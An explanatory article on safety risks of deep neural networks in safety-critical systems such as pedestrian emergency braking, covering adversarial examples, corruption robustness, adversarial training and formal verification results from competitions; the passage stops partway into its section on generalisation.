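# Robustness, generalisation, understanding and interaction: four kinds of safety risk from deep learning in safety-critical systems

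## What are the four risks, and why does deep learning need its own list?

A deep neural network is a function with many layers of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure fits the weights to examples, so nobody writes the function out by hand. Engineers now build such networks into cars, aircraft, medical devices and robots, where a wrong output can injure someone. A network can do harm in at least four ways. A tiny change to its input may flip its output (robustness). It may perform worse in use than in testing (generalisation). It may reach its answers from the wrong features of an image (understanding). Its outputs may combine badly with other components or with people (interaction).

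Automatic emergency braking for pedestrians can go wrong in all four ways. In a simple version, a camera behind the windscreen takes about thirty images a second. A detector network marks the regions of each image that contain a person and gives each mark a confidence score. A tracker joins the marks from successive images into a path to estimate where the person is heading. A controller compares that path with the car's own and applies the brakes if the two are about to meet. At 50 km/h the car covers almost 14 metres a second, so it travels about seven metres during a half-second delay in braking.

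This is a safety-critical system, which *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2019) describes as one where a serious malfunction or failure could mean death or serious harm to people or property. A hazard is a state of the whole system that can lead to such harm, such as the car not braking for a pedestrian. A wrong output from the detector is not a hazard by itself. For example, missing a man on the far pavement in one image out of thirty has no effect on what the car does. Braking hard for nothing is also a hazard, since a lorry may be close behind. Engineers cannot remove both hazards by adjusting the detector's confidence threshold, because lowering it reduces missed pedestrians but increases false detections.

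Two more terms come from safety engineering. The operational design domain is the set of conditions the manufacturer intends the system to work in, such as city streets at up to 60 km/h, by day or night, in rain but not in snow. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018), a review of verification methods for the car industry, adopts a definition of safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a safe system can still carry some risk. *Assurance of artificial intelligence and autonomous systems*, a short book from the British defence research laboratory Dstl, sets a similarly modest aim, which is to generate confidence in a system and describe how much confidence one has.

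### A function learned from examples

Xiaowei Huang's *Verification of Deep Learning Systems* (2017) describes image classification with two functions. The first, f, represents human perception and maps each image to the label a person would give it. The second, N, is the network, which approximates f. Nobody has a formula for f, so engineers train the network on many images that people have labelled. They repeatedly run the network on these images, compare its outputs with the labels and adjust the weights to reduce the error.

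Each inner node multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds them together with a constant, and passes on the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The output node with the largest value determines the label. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a toy network with two inputs, two inner layers of three nodes each, and all the constants set to zero. On the input (0, 1), the first inner layer computes 1, −2 and 1, and passes on 1, 0 and 1. The third node of the next layer has weights of −1, 4 and 9 on these values, so it computes −1 + 0 + 9 = 8. On the input (0, −1), the first inner layer passes on 0, 2 and 0, and the same node again computes 2 × 4 = 8.

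The effect of the weight of 9 depends on the input and on all the weights upstream of it. On the first input it adds 9, which the weight of −1 reduces to 8. On the second it adds nothing, although the node's value is the same both times. The toy network has a few dozen weights at most. Among the networks that Huang used in verification experiments, one for German traffic signs had 571,723 parameters and one for general photographs had more than 138 million.

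### Why the usual methods do not carry over

In conventional safety work, every line of code traces back to some high-level requirement, Chris Carter notes in slides for the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash. He asks whether anyone can say with confidence what a single parameter of a deep learning model does. Nobody can for the weight of 9, at least not in a form that an assessor could check against a requirement, though Carter adds that research on explaining networks is improving matters. The requirements themselves are also hard to specify fully. A manufacturer can write down "detect every pedestrian within 40 metres" but not what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, which is why it uses a network in the first place. The examples therefore have to stand in for the missing specification, with whatever gaps they contain.

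Deep learning also causes problems for coverage testing. For ordinary software, testers measure how much of the program their tests have exercised. The strictest common measure is modified condition/decision coverage. NASA developed it, and guidance for avionics software uses it for the most critical applications. For example, a hand-written rule might tell a car to brake if the radar *or* the camera reports an obstacle, *and* the car is moving. The measure requires tests showing that each of these three conditions can change the decision on its own. One such test would check that, when the car is moving and the camera reports no obstacle, a radar report changes the decision from "do not brake" to "brake". A test suite that does this for every decision in the program has exercised the program's logic fairly thoroughly.

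A network has almost no logic of that kind to exercise. In slides also titled *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, Xiaowei Huang writes a network as a program whose core is a loop that multiplies and adds, followed by a single "if the sum is above zero". A handful of images will run every line. Sun and colleagues say that the flow of control does not represent the knowledge that the network acquired in training. The obvious substitute is to require that each node be active for at least one test image, but they note that a few training images can achieve this. The opposite extreme is to treat every combination of active and inactive nodes as a separate path through the program. This represents the network faithfully, but by Huang's count it produces more than 2 to the power of 10,000 paths. Sun and colleagues propose four measures in between, which check whether a change in one group of nodes affects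 a group in the next layer. These help testers find bugs, but they do not show how often the brakes will fail, and Sun and colleagues call it arguable how far coverage ensures correct behaviour even in ordinary software.

Testers also cannot try every input. A colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can take 256 values, the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits. Ordinary programs also have too many inputs to try them all, but a tester who reads the code can usually sort the inputs into classes that it treats alike, then try one or two from each class and a few at the boundaries. According to Huang's 2017 slides, this is unsafe with a network because the function is so non-linear that failures may occur in small pockets of the input space, surrounded by inputs on which everything works.

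Two replies to this have some merit. Carter suggests covering concepts instead of pixels: the size, position and occlusion of objects, lighting, sensor noise, motion blur, weather and background. That space is far smaller and people can understand it, though Carter concedes that fully covering even one of these categories is difficult. The other reply is mathematical proof, which can deal with a whole region of inputs at once. Huang's research page at the University of Liverpool, updated in 2026, calls exact verification the gold standard but adds that the problem is NP-hard (the time known methods need can increase very rapidly as the network grows) and that the method does not scale to production networks.

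That leaves the test set, which is a sample. *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning* (2019) objects to the common practice of validating a network by its overall accuracy on randomly selected data, because an overall score is poorly suited to finding errors in rare cases. Suppose that 10,000 test images include 20 of pedestrians in rain at night. A detector that gets all 20 wrong and everything else right scores 99.8 per cent. A correct result on one image also doesn't show that the network will label a nearly identical image correctly. Huang's 2017 slides report a test of the network that had won a public competition for recognising traffic lights, with an accuracy above 90 per cent. Altering on average fewer than five of the 37,632 numbers in an image was enough to change the label.

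Deep learning needs its own list of risks mainly because a network can fail when nothing has malfunctioned. Conventional analysis looks for malfunctions, such as a broken sensor, a coding error or a message that arrives late. A network can miss a pedestrian even though every part of the car works as designed and the processor carries out each multiplication correctly, so a list of malfunctions would not include this failure.

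### Four ways to miss a pedestrian

Robustness risk is the risk that a small change to an input changes the output when it shouldn't. For example, a pedestrian detector marks a woman as she steps off the kerb in daylight, but misses her in the next image because noise in the camera's sensor has shifted some pixels by amounts no human would notice. This change is accidental, but an attacker can also search for such changes. Researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial examples.

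Suppose instead that the camera is working perfectly and it is raining at night. The manufacturer collected most of its training images on dry days, and its test images came from the same collection. The detector passed its tests, but on a wet road full of reflected headlights it misses people it would have found in the dry. Generalisation risk is the risk that a network performs worse in operation than in testing because the situations differ. This difference in the data is called distribution shift. In this example, night rain lies inside the operational design domain, so the manufacturer has said that the brakes will work there, but that doesn't guarantee that the training data covered those conditions.

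The third risk, understanding risk, is that a network represents its input wrongly or relies on irrelevant features. It is harder to notice because the outputs may all be correct. If most of the pedestrians in the training images were on crosswalks, white stripes predict the label "pedestrian" rather well, and a detector may come to rely on the stripes instead of the people. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no reliable connection with it is called a shortcut. The detector finds everyone on a crosswalk and does well in tests full of crosswalks, but it may miss a child who runs out between two parked cars. "Understanding" here refers to which features of the image drive the output, and does not imply that networks comprehend anything.

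Interaction risk is the risk that the way other components or people use a network's outputs leads to harm. Suppose the detector correctly marks a cyclist who has just dismounted, but only in every other image. The tracker's designers wrote a rule that drops any object that does not appear in several consecutive images, because otherwise the car would brake for objects that aren't there. The tracker therefore discards the marks, and the car does not slow down. Harm can also arise from how people use the system, since a driver who has come to rely on it may look at the road less. Of the four risks, this one is the least specific to deep learning, because conventional components also combine badly. However, a network's output may flicker from one image to the next, and the tracker's designers have no specification of when it will do so.

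The result on the road is the same in each case, but the repair is different. More images of rain at night may help the detector in wet conditions, but they won't fix the tracker's rule.

### Where the list comes from

The four-part list combines concerns that the research literature sets out separately. Much of the list can be traced through talks by Xiaowei Huang, whose laboratory at Liverpool works on certifying autonomous systems. In 2017 Huang named instability under adversarial examples and the difficulty of explaining networks to people, alongside broader concerns about ethics and accountability. Huang's slides on testing, from about 2018, list robustness and interpretability as the safety requirements and leave safety problems other than robustness to future work. Generalisation became prominent in 2021, when the abstract of a lecture on robots and autonomous systems, *Safety and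 reliability of deep learning* (Huang, 2021), named robustness and generalisation as the two major risks. That November, *Verification and Validation of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2021) listed four vulnerabilities: robustness, generalisation, security and explainability.

Two of those four carry over directly. Explainability, which concerns whether people can see how a network reaches its decisions, is close to understanding risk but not the same. The crosswalk detector would be dangerous even if someone could see that it relied on stripes, because the fault is that reliance, which opacity only makes hard to find. Security, which covers corrupted training data and breaches of privacy, has no separate place among the four risks, arguably because it is defined by who causes a failure and not by how the network goes wrong.

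The November slides don't mention interaction, but the same laboratory worked on it under other headings. In *Becoming an Expert*, Wei Huang (2022), then a doctoral student there, lists robustness, security and transparency as the problems of learned components, and separately considers how a component's failure affects the whole robot. One of the projects examined how well a system that uses a network to help estimate a robot's position from sensor data copes as a whole when the network's output is bad.

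Other groups divide the field differently; *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021) lists generalisation, robustness, explainability, plausibility and efficiency. A claim that a detector "is robust" can also mean different things in different communities. *Safely Entering the Deep* uses an older engineering definition of robustness, the degree to which a component functions correctly given invalid inputs *or stressful environmental conditions*. By that definition the detector's failure in night rain is a robustness problem, but machine learning researchers would more often call it a failure to generalise.

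### Different levels

Huang's November slides attach a level to the first two risks: robustness is local and belongs to the input, generalisation is global and belongs to the model. Writing the two out makes the difference plain. A network N is robust at an image x, up to a distance δ, if

N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ within δ of x.

The University of York's *2.3.3 Verification of the learned model*, a guidance page for assurance engineers, turns this into a measurement by finding the smallest change to x that alters the prediction. Both versions cover only one image and its neighbours, and neither depends on whether the prediction is correct. A detector that misses the woman at the kerb in the original image and in every slightly altered version is therefore perfectly robust for that image.

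Generalisation does refer to the right answer, and it refers to all the images the car will meet:

error in operation = probability that N(x) ≠ f(x), with x drawn from actual use.

"Actual use" means the operational profile, which is the probability of each kind of input, such as dry daylight or rain at night. The design domain specifies only which conditions are included. Because the error is an average over the profile, it can be very low even when the network is fragile at particular images. A network that is robust at each of a thousand sunny-day images may still have a high error in a rainy city.

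Neither formula depends on how N computes its outputs. Two detectors could return identical marks on every test image, and so score the same, even if one relied on human outlines and the other on stripes. Understanding risk concerns the internal computation, so to tell the two detectors apart, an engineer has to examine that computation or construct images that show people without stripes or stripes without people.

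The formulas do not include the tracker, the brakes or the driver. Interaction risk and hazards belong to the wider system, so evidence about the network alone never completes a safety case. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) argues that methods for establishing robustness on a given input can support low-level claims, but are insufficient by themselves to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system. For example, an engineer who proves that the detector will mark the woman at the kerb in every slightly altered version of one image still has to check how the tracker uses that detection.

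## How can a small change to an input cause an unsafe decision?

Suppose the detector's confidence threshold is 0.50 and the woman stepping off the kerb scores 0.55. Any change to the image that lowers her score by more than 0.05 removes the mark. If the mark is missing for long enough, the tracker drops her and the car does not brake. People judge a change to an image by how visible it is, but its effect on the score depends on how the changed pixels combine with the network's weights.

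### Measuring a small change

Robustness at an image x is defined over all images within a distance δ of x, but distance can be measured in different ways. Researchers usually treat an image as a list of numbers between 0 (black) and 1 (white) and measure a change to it with a norm. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single number, and the Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Adding 0.01 to each of 10,000 numbers is a change of 0.01 in the maximum norm but 1.0 in the Euclidean norm, while adding 0.5 to a single number is a change of 0.5 in both. A claim that a detector is "robust to 0.3" therefore means little unless the norm is specified.

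The images within a distance d of x form a norm ball of radius d around x. In *Towards the Quantification of Safety Risks in Deep Neural Networks*, Xu, Ruan and Huang (2020) call a ball safe if the network gives every image in it the same label as x. The maximum safe radius at x is the radius of the largest safe ball. They also add a label 0 for images where no label clearly beats the others, so if x has a clear label, a ball around it is not safe if any image inside gets label 0.

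Calculating this radius exactly is extremely difficult for a large network, so engineers look for upper and lower bounds. An attack searches for an altered image that gets a different label. If it succeeds at a distance of 0.02, the maximum safe radius is less than 0.02. A proof that every image within 0.005 of the original gets the same label shows that the radius is at least 0.005. A failed attack establishes neither bound, since a better search might have succeeded. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, therefore treat attacks as a source of insight for certification but not as a way to certify a network.

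### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 10,000 inputs, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing one input by 0.01 moves the score by only 0.0001. An attacker who knows the weights can change every input by 0.01, choosing each direction so that all the effects add up, and move the score by 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1.0. If the directions are random, as with sensor noise, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01.

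Both changes have the same size in the maximum norm, but one has a hundred times the effect of the other. The ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be a thousand. This explains how a network can work correctly despite visible random noise and still fail when the input contains a pattern that nobody can see.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015) proposed this explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A real network's output is a weighted sum of its inputs only as long as none of its nodes switches between passing on its sum and outputting zero. Their attack calculates how the network's error responds to a slight change in each input, then raises or lowers each input by the same small amount, whichever increases the error. In their best-known example, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7 per cent confidence,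 but "gibbon" with 99.3 per cent confidence after the attack shifted the pixels by about one brightness step out of 255.

The argument shows that the score can move by 1.0, but an image whose score clears the threshold by 5 would keep its label. The argument also applies to any weighted sum with many inputs, so it does not show that depth is the cause. When the input changes by more, some nodes switch, and the directions calculated at the start are no longer the worst ones. Stronger attacks therefore take many small steps and recalculate the directions after each.

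### Stickers, rain and sensor noise

The panda attack changed image data inside a computer. Doing the same to a car would require access to the data passing between the camera and the detector, and someone with that access could probably disable the brakes more easily. Changing a physical object requires no such access. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern designed to work at different distances and angles. In video from a moving car, their target network read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit in 84.8 per cent of the frames they tested. The stickers cover few pixels but change them a great deal, so the altered image lies far outside any small ball in the maximum norm. The network only classified signs. It did not have to find them in a street scene, a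 task that is harder to attack or defend.

How long the effect lasts matters more for safety than how subtle it is. Suppose sensor noise makes the detector miss the woman in one image out of ten, independently each time. The chance of five misses in a row is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, and a tracker that tolerates a few gaps will still follow her. But a pattern printed on her coat is in every image, so if it makes the detector miss her once, it is likely to keep doing so for as long as the car needs to brake.

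Natural changes, such as dirt on the lens or heavy rain, fall between these cases because nobody chooses their direction, but they persist from one image to the next. The standard test comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), who applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to the test photographs of ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes. Each corruption comes in five strengths. *A Simple Way to Make Neural Networks Robust Against Diverse Image Corruptions* (Rusak, Schott and colleagues, 2020) reports that ResNet-50, a widely used network, labelled about 76 per cent of the clean photographs correctly and about 39 per cent of the corrupted ones, averaged over all kinds and strengths.

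That is a large loss without any attacker, but it differs from the panda example because the strongest corruptions are obvious to anyone, and some hide part of what a person would need to recognise the object. The corruptions also come from image-processing formulas, and real snow on a lens may be easier or harder to handle.

### When the scene changes and the output does not

In all the failures so far, the output changes while what a person sees stays the same. The opposite error, where a person sees a change but the output stays the same, is at least as dangerous in a braking system. Xu and colleagues take an image that the network and a person label the same way, alter it, and sort the possible disagreements as follows.

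| | Person can no longer tell | Person gives the old label | Person gives a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network is unsure | no error | uncertainty example | uncertainty example |
| Network gives the old label | adversarial example | no error | invariant example |
| Network gives a new label | adversarial example | adversarial example | no error |

An invariant example is an image altered so that a person would label it differently but the network's label stays the same. For example, a detector might still report an empty road after the image is altered to show a child on it. An uncertainty example is one that a person can label easily but the network cannot classify confidently. Xu and colleagues describe a car that tries to hand back control in such a situation, when the driver has stopped concentrating because the car seemed to be driving well.

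The "no error" in the bottom right corner is too strong. The person and the network may both change their labels and still disagree, for instance if the person now sees a cyclist and the network's label is now "lorry". Xu and colleagues say only that no obvious error can be inferred from the cells on the diagonal.

Invariant examples also show why a larger safe ball is not always better. At dusk, the woman's dark grey coat might match the dark grey tarmac so closely that no pixel of her differs from the road behind her by more than 8 brightness steps out of 255. The image with her and the same image without her are then within 8/255 (about 0.03) of each other in the maximum norm. A detector that is robust at that radius must give the same answer for both images, so it is wrong about one of them. The desirable amount of robustness therefore depends on the contrast in each image, but tests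 nearly always use a single radius for a whole collection.

### Training on attacked images

The most common defence is adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each image, whereas adversarial training first searches the ball around the image for a version with a particularly high error and reduces the error on that version. The search must be repeated whenever the weights change, so training takes several times as long. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used a one-step search on images of handwritten digits, which reduced the error rate on attacked images from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent.

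RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests such networks with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed 186 of its entries, the latest from 2024. The most robust network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, labelled 93.6 per cent of the unaltered images correctly and 75.28 per cent under attack, at a radius of 8/255 in the maximum norm. On ImageNet, the leaderboard uses half that radius, and the 30 entries averaged 73.12 per cent on unaltered images and 46.69 per cent under attack. Even after years of work on the problem, the best of these networks mislabels about a quarter of the tiny photographs when they are altered in ways that are hard to see, and a typical one mislabels more than half of the larger photographs.

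These figures are also upper limits, because a stronger attack could only lower them. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for further ImageNet networks under two attacks. One network scored 48.4 per cent under a 100-step search and 42.4 per cent under AutoAttack, so using only the 100-step search would have overstated its robustness by six points. The training method seems to matter a good deal, since two networks of the same design, each with 87.8 million parameters, scored 38.8 and 53.1 per cent under AutoAttack.

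Adversarial training usually makes a network less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel complains that papers rarely show by how much, because they do not report the accuracy of a normally trained network of the same design. Where that figure was available for exactly the same design, accuracy fell by an average of between 4 and 14 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the norm. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average fall was 7.9 points, against a typical accuracy of 96 per cent for normal training, so errors on unaltered images rise from about 4 in 100 to about 12 in 100. A hybrid of a robust network and a normally trained one came closest to the best normal accuracy, at 4.27 points below it.

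For emergency braking, this looks like a poor trade unless attacks are common, because the manufacturer would prevent some failures that an attacker could cause but accept more failures in ordinary driving. The benefits don't reliably extend to bad weather either. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) found in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* that adversarial training helped with noise and blur but made networks worse in simulated fog and at low contrast. They attribute this to networks relying less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog disturbs.

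### Proving that a ball is safe

The simplest method of proof, interval bounds, is short enough to do by hand. Take a network with two inputs and two inner nodes:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.1

ReLU replaces a node's sum with zero if the sum is negative. A positive y means "pedestrian". For the two-pixel image (0.6, 0.2), the difference node outputs 0.4, the sum node outputs 0 because 0.6 + 0.2 − 1 is negative, and y is 0.5.

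Now let each input move by up to 0.1, so that x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The difference node outputs at least 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The sum node outputs at most 0.7 + 0.3 − 1 = 0. So y is at least 0.2 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.3, and all of the infinitely many images in the ball get the label "pedestrian".

The method fails at a radius of 0.2, where x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.8 and x₂ between 0 and 0.4. The difference node can output as little as 0 and the sum node as much as 0.2, which gives a lower bound of 0 − 0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1. The true minimum is 0.1, at (0.4, 0.4), so the network is robust. The bound is too low because the difference node reaches 0 only when x₁ is 0.4, and the sum node reaches 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.8. Interval bounds combine the worst case of each node as if x₁ could have both values at once. In a deep network this error grows from layer to layer, so a negative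 bound is not evidence of a real counterexample.

An exact solver keeps track of the shared inputs. It uses the fact that the network becomes a simple weighted sum once one knows which nodes output zero. In this ball x₁ − x₂ is never negative, so only the sum node can go either way:

- If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, then y = x₁ − x₂ + 0.1, which is at least 0.1.
- If x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, then y = 1.1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.3.

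The minimum is therefore 0.1, so the ball is safe. But each node that can go either way may double the number of cases, so 50 such nodes can give more than a million billion cases.

The leading tools use a compromise called branch and bound. They first calculate bounds that take little computation, then split the problem only where those bounds are too loose. For the two-pixel image, a single split at x₁ = 0.6 is enough. In the half where x₁ is at most 0.6, the difference node outputs at least 0 and the sum node outputs 0, so y is at least 0.1. In the other half, the difference node outputs at least 0.2 and the sum node at most 0.2, so y is again at least 0.1. With images of thousands of pixels, splitting the inputs one by one would take too long, so the tools mostly split on the nodes.

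Xu and colleagues calculate a different bound by dividing the score by the fastest rate at which it can change inside the ball. In the example, the score is 0.5 and falls by at most 2 for each unit of distance, which guarantees a radius of 0.25. Interval bounds without splitting guarantee 0.175, and the maximum safe radius is 0.35, since y reaches zero at (0.6, 0.55). Their method needs the network's outputs but not its weights, so they could apply it to large ImageNet networks. However, they have to search for the fastest rate, and if the search misses the point where the score changes fastest, the calculated radius is too large.

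### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network at all. It makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and takes the most common label. The noise is Gaussian, with a standard deviation σ that the engineer chooses. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the winning label has a probability of at least p under this noise, and p is above one half, then no change smaller than

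R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

in the Euclidean norm can alter the majority label. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a Gaussian variable falls with probability p. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is 0.32. Moving the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. In the worst case a movement of distance d lowers the 1.28 by d/σ, and the label keeps its majority until that number reaches zero.

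A Euclidean radius of 0.32 is small. Spread evenly over 10,000 inputs, it allows each to change by 0.0032, less than one brightness step out of 255. Cohen and colleagues could certify 49 per cent of ImageNet test images, which have about 150,000 inputs each, at a radius of 0.5.

The guarantee is statistical because engineers have to estimate p from samples. If the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "pedestrian", they can say with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 0.62. A larger radius needs more copies or stronger noise, and stronger noise makes the network less accurate. The theorem applies to the majority vote, so the car has to compute this vote while driving. At thirty images a second and 1,000 copies of each, the detector would have to run 30,000 times a second.

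### What the verification tools reach

Tools that prove robustness compete each year in VNN-COMP, where the organisers run them on the same problems with equally expensive hardware. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen tools took part in 2026. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound tool, came first in both years. The table gives some of its 2026 results from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

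| Task | Parameters | Change allowed | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision advice (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | ranges of 5 inputs | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 1/255 on every input | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 1 to 15 on every input | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | from one pixel to all | 18 | 0 | 0 |

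Verification tools have become faster on ACAS Xu, whose 45 neural networks advise pilots which way to turn. The original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of about two minutes per problem. These proofs cover single pieces of advice, not a whole flight, in which each turn changes the networks' next inputs.

Some of the 18 VGG-16 problems let only a single pixel change, so the result is weaker evidence than it seems that proof scales to large networks. The difficulty of a proof also depends on the radius and the number of inputs that may change. The traffic sign networks are about a hundredth of the size of VGG-16, yet no tool proved any case. They are designed for cheap hardware, and nearly all their weights are +1 or −1. The most accurate of them labels 96.45 per cent of German test signs correctly, so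 there would have been little sign of the 36 counterexamples in an ordinary test.

The proportions in the table do not measure how robust the networks are, because the people who propose the problems choose them to be difficult. For the vision transformers they removed the images that an attack could break as well as those that were easy to prove. A better measure comes from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained specifically to make proofs easier, and then checked on 10,000 test images each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Four of the results were:

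| Images and radius | Network | Correct when unaltered | Proved correct in the whole ball | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard kept 75.28 per cent accuracy under attack at 8/255, while the standard network here was proved safe on 35.49 per cent of images. Most of the difference comes from the networks. The verifier ran out of time on only 1.34 per cent of the images, and even if all of those were safe, the total would be less than 37 per cent. Training a network so that a tool can prove things about it greatly reduces its accuracy, and the standard one here misclassifies more than four in ten unaltered images. At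 the smaller radius of 2/255, the verifier does limit the result, at least for the wider network.

The competition has no full-size pedestrian detector. The closest problem uses a cut-down version of YOLOv2, a well-known object detector, on images of 52 by 52 pixels. The tool has to prove that at least one box still marks the right object with enough confidence under every allowed change to the image. α,β-CROWN proved 66 of the 72 cases. This is the right property to test for missed pedestrians, but it does not rule out extra boxes around objects that aren't there, which could make a car brake hard for no reason.

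### Can the proofs be trusted?

Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN had one such answer, NeuralSAT had 94, and an early prototype had 955, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had none. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

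A tool's clean record is limited evidence that its proofs are correct, because the organisers can catch a false proof only if someone has a counterexample or knows the answer in advance. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT claimed proofs for all 200 cases, against 123 for the overall winner, and received full marks. Its claims may have been correct, but the proposers had removed nearly all the images with known counterexamples, so a program that output "proved" every time would have received the same score. The proposers warn that this set may not reveal unsound tools. Other problem sets now contain hidden counterexamples to help detect them, and Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of getting tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

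Rounding is a subtler problem. Most proofs treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but a processor rounds every result, and two processors may add the same numbers in a different order. Very close to a boundary, these differences can change the label. Until 2026 the competition accepted counterexamples that broke a problem's rules by a small amount, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now require the altered input to obey the limits exactly, but still allow a difference of 0.0001 in the output without a penalty. For a safety case, this means that a proof with a tiny margin may not hold on the chip in the car.

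### Do norm balls miss the real hazards?

A sceptical engineer might object that this answers the wrong question, because no pedestrian has ever been hidden by a change of 8/255 to every pixel in the least favourable direction. The objection is largely right about what the balls contain. If the woman in a dark coat stands one pixel further left, the pixels along her outline may change by 0.6, so a ball of radius 0.03 excludes even this ordinary change. Nearly all of the ball consists of faint speckle patterns that no camera would produce.

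The reply is that the same tools can verify other sets of images. A semantic change is one that an engineer describes by what happens in the scene, such as fog or a rotation of the camera. A simple model of fog mixes each pixel with a light grey of 0.8:

x′ = (1 − t) × x + t × 0.8

where t is the density of the fog, from 0 to 1. The two-pixel network shows the advantage. At half density the image (0.6, 0.2) becomes (0.7, 0.5), so a ball that contains it needs a radius of 0.3. Interval bounds on that ball give −0.3 and prove nothing. But only t varies here, and the bounds can use t directly. For densities up to 0.5, the difference node computes 0.4 × (1 − t), which is at least 0.2, and the sum node outputs at most 0.2, so y is at least 0.1 and the label is safe. The network changes its label at a density of about 0.58.

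Replacing the grey with black turns fog into darkness. The network then keeps the label "pedestrian" all the way to a completely black image, although x₁ has moved by 0.6, beyond the maximum safe radius of 0.35. So a small safe radius doesn't imply that the network is fragile to a particular realistic change. A proof of robustness to darkness isn't entirely reassuring either, because the network still labels the image "pedestrian" when no person could tell whether it shows one. Xu and colleagues would count that as an adversarial example.

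Rotation is harder because each pixel of a rotated image depends on the angle in a complicated way. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) gave what it describes as the first proofs of robustness to rotation with realistic blending of neighbouring pixels. One approach is to find the lowest and highest value of each pixel over a range of angles and then verify the network over the resulting box. This brings back some of the original problem, because the box includes combinations of pixel values that no single angle produces.

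MetaRoom, one of several semantic problems in the 2026 competition, concerns a camera moving through a room. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 cases and found counterexamples in six. But the camera moves only about a hundredth of a millimetre, or turns about 0.00025 of a degree. A car at 50 km/h travels a hundredth of a millimetre in less than a millionth of a second. The problem also uses boxes of pixel values, so the six counterexamples may be images that no camera position would produce.

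A more flexible approach puts a second network, called a generator, in front of the one to be verified. The generator turns a few numbers into an image, and the tool analyses both networks together. In one problem, the generator slants handwritten digits (a shear), and six tools solved all 72 cases, with 64 proofs and eight counterexamples. In another, the generator draws a camera image of a vehicle ahead from a stated distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. The network being verified estimates the distance from the image, and the tool has to prove that the estimate stays close to the stated distance. Since only five numbers vary, α,β-CROWN could handle combined networks of up to 68 million parameters. It settled 20 of the 21 cases, and in 12 of those the estimate could go outside the allowed range.

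The objection is a good one against norm balls but not against verification in general. However, the mathematical description may still not match the weather. The fog formula uses the same density for the whole image, but real fog hides a building 200 metres away long before it hides a person 20 metres away. An engineer can add the distance to each object to the formula, and the proof will then hold for that formula. A verifier cannot check whether the formula resembles fog on an actual street, so the manufacturer would have to compare the simulated images with photographs.

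## Why does a network that passed its tests fail in a new situation?

A manufacturer tests its pedestrian detector on images it has collected, and the score depends on which situations those images show. If the car later encounters a different mix of situations, the error rate can be several times higher, even though the network has not changed.

### One network, two error rates

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* writes the generalisation error of a network N as a sum over all possible images x:

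error = Σ [N(x) ≠ f(x)] × p(x)

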